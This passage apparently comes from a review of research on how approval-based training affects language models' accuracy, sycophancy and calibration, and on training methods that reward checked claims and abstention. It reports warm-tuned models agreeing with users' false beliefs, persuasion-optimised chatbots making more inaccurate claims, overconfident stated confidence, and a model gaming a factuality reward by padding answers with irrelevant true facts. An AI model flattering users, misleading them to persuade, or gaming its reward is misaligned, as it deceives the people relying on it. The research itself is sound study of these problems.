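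The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on the trivia test TriviaQA. The average rise on these plain questions was 7.43 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which probably reflects the harder versions of the questions described below.

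In the harder versions, the researchers added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the study gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

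A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the additional errors. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

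Most of the warm models kept their general abilities. They did about as well as the originals on mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers suggest that warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction in human writing, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. This explanation fits the larger effect when users are sad or mistaken, but it fits less well with the increase in errors on plain trivia questions, where the user has made no claim to contradict.

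The researchers tried to keep the content the same when rewriting the replies, but they acknowledge that the warm and cold versions may differ in more than tone. For instance, a rewrite that softened a correction would teach a model to be vaguer as well as friendlier. However, a developer who asked for friendlier replies could make the same change by accident.

Instructions to be warm produced some of the effect without fine-tuning. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a test of two models that received only such instructions. When the user stated a wrong belief, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. The results were weaker and less consistent than with training.

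### Rewarding persuasion

A reward for changing people's minds does not measure truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

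They tried two ways of making openly available Llama models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion. The second used a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. For each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2. (This method selects among a model's replies without retraining it, but it favors the same replies that training on the reward would.)

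Selecting for persuasion with the reward model therefore reduced accuracy slightly, while imitating persuasive examples did not. Changing the model's instructions could reduce accuracy much more. The most persuasive of eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction increased the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

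Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five. This makes it hard to tell how well informed participants would be at the end.

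The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of persuasion, not the cause of it. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Making more claims made the models more persuasive, but the claims were apparently less accurate when there were many. Raters who have no time to check may find a long list of specific claims convincing even if some are false.

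### When human feedback reduces falsehoods

RLHF has also reduced falsehoods, starting with the 2022 projects that made it well known. InstructGPT invented material about half as often as its base model on tasks that supplied a text raters could check the answer against. Anthropic's larger models also improved, except on TriviaQA, which asks for the kind of fact that raters were not expected to look up.

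The approval formula would predict this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. Neither project set out to test what raters could check, and the comparison between InstructGPT and its base model includes the effect of fine-tuning on examples. InstructGPT's larger versions also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, which provides no text to check answers against. Without such a text, raters can still catch some falsehoods from their own knowledge.

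The repaired reading experiment is cleaner evidence, because it measures accuracy immediately before and after RLHF. Its reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which reflect style as well as substance, but accuracy still rose by 23 points. Part of that gain may be the model recovering skills it already had. Before RLHF it scored 49%, no better than guessing, even though it could read the whole passage, and Chandna and colleagues attribute that low score mostly to their limited fine-tuning.

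Giving raters more time helps only if the reward reflects what they find. In the original reading experiment, the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit. Most of what they learned from careful checking was lost because the reward model saw the arguments without the passage. Judges given three minutes then accepted 65% of the errors. Giving raters longer would probably have made little difference unless the reward model also had the passage.

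When Wen and colleagues replaced the training reward with true correctness, the models got more answers right, and the human false positive rate rose much less. For programs, judges also became more confident and better calibrated. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make errors more convincing. But approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, so a developer who compared versions by human ratings alone could have chosen a less accurate model. (Developers can also build rewards from automatic fact checks, which is a different way to bring the reward closer to the truth.)

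### Small models and current assistants

The strongest results come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on one narrow reward. Developers of current assistants combine many kinds of training data and rewards, and one reward may offset the damage from another. The percentages from the shop and the reading task therefore aren't reliable estimates for current assistants.

Warmth training reduced accuracy in GPT-4o as well as in the smaller models. The persuasion reward model added about 0.6 points of persuasion on average to commercial models, compared with 2.3 for open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may give more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. Training a model on the reward, instead of using the reward to choose among finished replies, might have a larger effect.

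The same researchers also compared two releases of GPT-4o that they believe to be the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of post-training on a real product. But OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so it is unclear whether approval training caused the differences. The researchers also told both versions to persuade, which most users don't do.

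Developers now train models partly with rewards from software that checks answers, which removes the need for human approval in much of mathematics and programming. For open-ended answers, they still rely on learned reward models and AI judges, whose scores only approximate what the developer wants, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Human checking also becomes more expensive as models produce longer reasoning, and on the hardest tasks even experts may need a model's help to find errors. Rewards may therefore match the truth more closely in some subjects than in others, in which case a model's accuracy in mathematics would be a poor guide to its accuracy in medicine or history.

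Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably prevent misleading language. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. But GPT-4o-mini is an ordinary model that was prompted to reason, and a reasoning model trained on verified answers could behave differently.

Who gives the approval also matters. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the original reading experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgments, but they accept that training on users' ratings has produced misleading behavior in real products. A developer can give paid raters source documents and time to read them. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and if they rate the response immediately, they are much like the shoppers who could see only the price.

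## Calibration studies: does confidence follow accuracy?

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure the chatbot sounds. This protects them only if the chatbot sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Calibration studies compare confidence with accuracy, and some appear to disagree because they measure different kinds of confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, it might give "B" a probability of 80% and divide the rest among the other letters. Its stated confidence is a number it writes when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". Its wording also conveys confidence, since "It's Suriname" sounds surer than "I think it's Suriname". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well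 calibrated in one of these ways and badly in another, and that users see only the text.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. But the model phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so readers get no warning about the 15 errors.

A model generates its stated confidence like any other text, rather than simply reading it off an internal probability. According to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the number may reflect patterns from training, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. A fluent but mistaken argument could therefore raise both the model's stated confidence and the reader's confidence.

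### Scoring ten answers

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often one group for each tenth of the scale, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average difference, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

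where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in group $m$. The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, $p_i$, and the result, $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower values are better for both. Researchers also use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

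Suppose a model gets four of the first five questions right and two of the last five, for a total of six out of ten. The table shows three ways it might assign confidence.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the last five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the last five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

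In the top row, the model is overconfident by 10 points on half the answers and by 20 points on the other half, which gives an ECE of 0.15. For the Brier score, a right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81.

The bottom row shows that a calibrated model can still often be wrong. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but four of its ten answers are false. This is why the theoretical bounds on hallucination can apply to well-calibrated models. Readers also can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this weakness, but it also depends on accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 90% and whose answers are right 90% of the time scores 0.09, much better than the 0.20 in the middle row, though both have an ECE of zero. A drop in the Brier score may therefore reflect higher accuracy rather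 than more trustworthy confidence.

### Early evidence that models can judge their answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' internal confidence predicted their accuracy. They studied models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

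Open questions have no list of options, so the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true" served as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration considerably. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model several of its own attempts. For example, a prompt asking whether "James Monroe" was the correct answer for the third US president also listed the model's other attempts, two of which were "Thomas Jefferson".

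Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUC of 0.86. On other tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage to 0.93 for arithmetic, and the model's confidence was often badly wrong, usually too low. A model can therefore learn to predict its own errors, but its predictions may be unreliable on subjects outside that training.

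### Before and after post-training

The claim that RLHF destroys calibration comes in large part from calibration curves OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. The model's internal confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but matched it much less closely afterwards. The curves cover only part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Although calibration worsened on those questions, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

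Comparing model releases can give a different picture of calibration than comparing stages of training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

More recent models also lose calibration during post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. They calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from studies that score only the chosen answer.

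| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, base → assistant | ECE, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in every case. The loss of calibration varied widely and was larger for the smaller model in each family. The researchers also tested the post-trained models without the chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from the training itself. Because the comparison covers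 all of post-training, it doesn't isolate the contribution of RLHF.

### Confidence in a meaning

Confidence is harder to measure on ordinary questions than on multiple-choice tests because a model can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either phrase understates its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. They collected 50 replies to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer. If 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They then checked whether, on questions where the most common answer had 70% confidence, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

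In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which again shows that good calibration doesn't require many right answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining could produce this calibration without anyone aiming for it. As with single statements, pretraining tends to shift probability away from answers that have too much, because this lowers the average penalty. For meanings, the model can easily learn this adjustment only if it can already estimate, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers have proved only parts of this explanation, but their experiments fit its predictions.

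It also predicts which stages of post-training might harm calibration. Fine-tuning on examples usually uses the same penalty as pretraining, while preference tuning doesn't. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the one fine-tuned on examples were fairly well calibrated, but the third, which was fine-tuned and then trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This is evidence that preference tuning harms calibration, though it comes from only one family of models, and the method wasn't RLHF with a separate reward model.

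### When the model reasons first

Step-by-step reasoning disrupts this kind of calibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't estimate its final answer at the start. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers. If 30 of the 50 attempts at each question give the right answer, confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%. That calibration error is large, but it is unlikely to lead anyone to trust a false answer. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones.

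The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tests models that take images and text, reports that reasoning usually made the probability of the final answer a worse guide to accuracy. For one model on visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.20. But agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. A likely reason is that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning. Once it has written "so the total must be 12", it will give "12" a high probability as the final answer even if the reasoning was wrong. Repeating the whole process can reveal the uncertainty, because another attempt may reach a different answer.

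Stated confidence also gives mixed results. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. More reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers, with ECE rising by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This comparison shows only the potential harm of more reasoning, because it excludes questions where more reasoning corrects an error.

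In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. The models were right 48.7% of the time, and giving them more time to reason made them more overconfident. Access to search raised accuracy to 89.3%. When a question depends on missing information, finding that information may help much more than reasoning longer.

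ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, had a more favorable result for reasoning. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Some of the improvement could come from better accuracy, and the highest setting brought no further gain.

Training a model to reason can harm its calibration more than letting it reason for longer, but calibration improved in one experiment. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it only for right answers. The questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

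The trained model's ECE only appears to show better calibration. It equals the model's error rate, 0.37, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The Brier score, also 0.37, fits the same pattern. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again matching the error rate. The AUC was 0.50 on both the original task and the others, so the model's stated confidence had become useless for spotting errors, even though training had made it more accurate on the original task.

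### Is the information lost or just unexpressed?

After this training, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers still held some information about accuracy. When Damani and colleagues used the probability of the words in the model's final answer instead of its stated confidence, the AUC on the training task rose from 0.50 to 0.72. These probabilities were also far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On the other question sets, their AUC was only 0.60.

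Kadavath and colleagues found an even simpler fix for an early RLHF model. Its internal confidence was badly miscalibrated, but changing the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely options, largely corrected this on three tests. With two possible answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 lowers a confidence of 97% to 80%, and 60% to 54%. The answers keep the same order from most to least confident, so this fix can work only if the model is still more confident in its more reliable answers. The researchers cautioned that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature can't correct.

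In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Instruction tuning made internal confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones but made the percentages less accurate, which supports the distinction between order and scale. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

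A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer either as their own reply or as a suggestion from the user, then asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own, by an average of about 16 percentage points for internal confidence, 18 for a stated percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining. The framing made little difference to the largest Llama model's stated confidence, where the gaps were under 3 points.

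*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to how a question was phrased than the base version. Adjusting the temperature can lower confidence that is uniformly too high, but it can't make a model equally confident in two versions of the same question.

The two 2026 comparisons of base and post-trained models both found that post-training damages internal calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it also made stated confidence less calibrated, while Terranova and colleagues found that it consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence. The difference may come from the tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, so a model that endorses whatever it sees would do very badly. Terranova and colleagues measured the confidence that models gave with their answers,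 which is closer to ordinary use. Even so, stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the four measures they compared, behind internal probabilities, repeated sampling and verbal hedges.

Post-training often makes models' internal confidence too high, and preference tuning is a likely cause, but the effect on stated confidence is less consistent. Models can also retain information about which answers are doubtful without including it in their responses. The claim that RLHF destroys calibration is therefore too strong.

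### Stated confidence in recent assistants

Some recent assistants report their confidence fairly accurately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

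Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, scored worst at 0.367. Models from the previous Gemini generation scored better, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories, which shows that post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence.

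A model that is well calibrated on one test may be poorly calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts and tables. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% and answered 97% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated an average confidence of only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for the best score in the other test, stated 98% and got 84% right.

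The models may have been well calibrated on the quiz partly because its questions were easy. On harder questions about financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol got 83% right when it had only the relevant documents and 79% when it had to find them among many others. Sánchez found that the models' stated confidence did not fully reflect their errors on this test. The test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and some of Sánchez's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

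Accuracy isn't a reliable guide to calibration either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in mathematical proofs. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task, but its ECE was 0.27.

Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so it is difficult to establish a trend across releases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All included results for dozens of tests, but none included calibration. The reviewers acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

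### What readers infer from the wording

Most users never ask a model for a percentage, so its wording matters more to them. Even hedged wording conveys confidence imprecisely, and the same degree of hedging can leave different readers with different beliefs. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages what range of confidence they thought an AI's phrasing expressed. For English phrases, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into very doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into very confident ones.

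Models also don't reliably hedge where they should. Terranova and colleagues cite research showing that models often express doubt, but not in a way that consistently matches their internal confidence. More hedging alone would not solve this, since adding "I think" to every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence gets lost between the model and the reader. They recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and of a version of GPT-4o on trivia. They then had each model explain its answers and asked 301 people, across two experiments, how likely each answer was to be right.

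People who read the models' usual explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right. People used to more reliable answers might reasonably have expected better, so the amount of overestimation may be different for everyday questions.

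In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers noticed hedges at the start of an answer. They were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at judging accuracy. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, and the statistical analysis favored no real difference. This is stronger evidence about length than preference votes provide, because the researchers varied the length themselves.

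Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From the second experiment, they kept only the responses in which people had seen a doubtful explanation for a low-confidence answer, a moderately sure one for a medium-confidence answer, or a sure one for a high-confidence answer. These people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A few words could therefore convey some of the information that the models' internal confidence held about likely errors.

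But matching the wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most knew little about the subjects, and participants who rejected a model's answer chose the right one only 33% of the time. Readers can use an accurate expression of doubt to see that an answer needs checking, but they still need another source to find the right one.

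## Experiments that train models for accuracy and honest uncertainty

If models sound better informed than they are because training rewards approval, rewarding accuracy should narrow the gap. It did in several experiments, although every method had a drawback and most of the models were small.

Rewarding correct answers in math and programming does not seem to be enough to make models factually reliable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts for long factual answers, then checked the claims with web searches. The searches supported 51% of the claims from Qwen 2.5 but only 38% of those from QwQ, its reasoning counterpart. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. The pattern was similar but weaker for DeepSeek's models. The searches supported 55% of the claims from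 the ordinary V3 and 45% of those from the reasoning model, R1, while the judge preferred R1's answers 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning for the reasoning models concentrated on math and code and neglected facts. The comparison can't confirm this, because any difference in the models' training could have contributed to the results.

### Rewarding checked claims

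Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models for accuracy without human raters. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of several hundred well-known people. They scored each biography with the FActScore method, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and another model to check them against Wikipedia. For each person, they compared the biographies in all 45 possible pairs and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They then tuned the model directly on these pairs, as a developer might with pairs ranked by people. They repeated the process with answers to medical questions.

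The table shows the average number of claims per answer for three versions of Llama 2 when asked about people and illnesses that were not in the training data.

| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
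| Tuned on checked claims | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

The model tuned on checked claims made about two fewer correct claims per biography than the RLHF version, but less than half as many wrong ones. On medical questions, it made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the RLHF version.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and had a base model answer it 20 times. If 70% of the answers agreed on 1955, the claim scored 0.7. This can work because base models tend to be well calibrated. Wrong claims per biography fell from 6.5 to 3.5, but correct claims also fell, from 13.5 to 11.7, so the model became more accurate partly by making fewer claims.

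Training on one subject also improved accuracy on the other, though by less. Further training Meta's chat model on biographies raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 77.4% to 82.1%. Training it on medical answers instead raised that share to 79.6%, nearly half the gain. Training on biographies improved the accuracy of its medical answers by about a third as much as training on medical answers did.

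### Does accuracy make answers worse to read?

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the fluency of their models with that of the version fine-tuned on examples. GPT-4 rated the model tuned on Wikipedia checks more fluent in only 33 of 100 cases, but it rated the two models tuned on their own confidence more fluent in 75 and 80 cases. The model tuned on Wikipedia checks was the most accurate but lost some fluency, while the other two improved on both measures. The test was small and used a single automatic judge, but it suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and fluency is avoidable.

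Chen and colleagues examined the related problem that a model can become more accurate by being less helpful. A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true can score well by writing one safe sentence. If the reward also counts the number of true claims, the model can pad its answer with true but irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

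Their solution was a reward with three parts,

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web searches support. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and the judge's preference count. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to reason before answering, and used different versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of requests, with GPT-4o judging the final answers.

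| Parts of the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail gave the best factual scores and the least popular answers, because the model had added general statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the reward for detail with one for preference made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with a reward for accuracy alone. Most of the apparent conflict between accuracy and helpfulness therefore came from leaving preference out of the reward.

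Chen and colleagues also tuned a model on preference pairs, much as Tian and colleagues had. It was almost as accurate, at 67.8%, but the judge preferred it to the original only 37.8% of the time. Because they chose the pairs for accuracy alone, the fairest comparison is with the 43.5% in the table's second row. By that comparison, the training method accounts for about 6 points of the difference, and adding preference to the reward accounts for the other 11.

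All of these scores come from automatic checkers and judges. Chen and colleagues did not use human evaluation because they considered it too expensive, and a preference for an answer does not measure its fluency. Checking claims during training also takes a lot of time or hardware. The original checker took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds, but the faster version ran on 32 high-end processors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes avoiding searches during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model for truthfulness. The reward depends on how many relevant facts an answer includes and how many of its claims are true.

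### Teaching answers the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers is simpler, but it may increase hallucinations if the facts are unfamiliar to the model. Chen and colleagues cite several studies as evidence of this, including one from 2024 by Zorik Gekhman and others. A training example can teach a model to retrieve a fact it has already learned, but an example containing an unfamiliar fact may teach it to state facts without any basis.

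Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported results in *TruthRL* that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters, on the reference answers to a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested it on new CRAG questions and three other question sets. When the model had to answer from memory, its average error rate rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. About two-thirds of the rise came from the model no longer abstaining on any questions. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, from 32.1% to 24.8%.

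Wei and colleagues think this probably happened because the model learned to produce content beyond its knowledge. But they did not compare training on familiar and unfamiliar facts. Fine-tuning on reference answers also cut accuracy on school math problems from 83.0% to 16.3%, which unfamiliar facts can hardly explain. The model may have learned to give short answers without working through the problem.

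Training a model on its own answers did less harm. The researchers used reasoning that the model had written and that ended in the right answer. For questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, they used reasoning that ended in "I don't know". The average error rate afterward was 56.8%, only slightly higher than before.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The main method in *TruthRL* gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

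Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all eight responses score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, which gives an abstention 0, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. On another question where the six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the abstentions become less likely. Answering has a positive expected reward only when the model is right more than half the time, just as in a test that deducts one point for each error.

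The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the four question sets. Wei and colleagues define "hallucination rate" as the share of all questions answered wrongly, but the last column excludes correctly answered questions from the total.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | | |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
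| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
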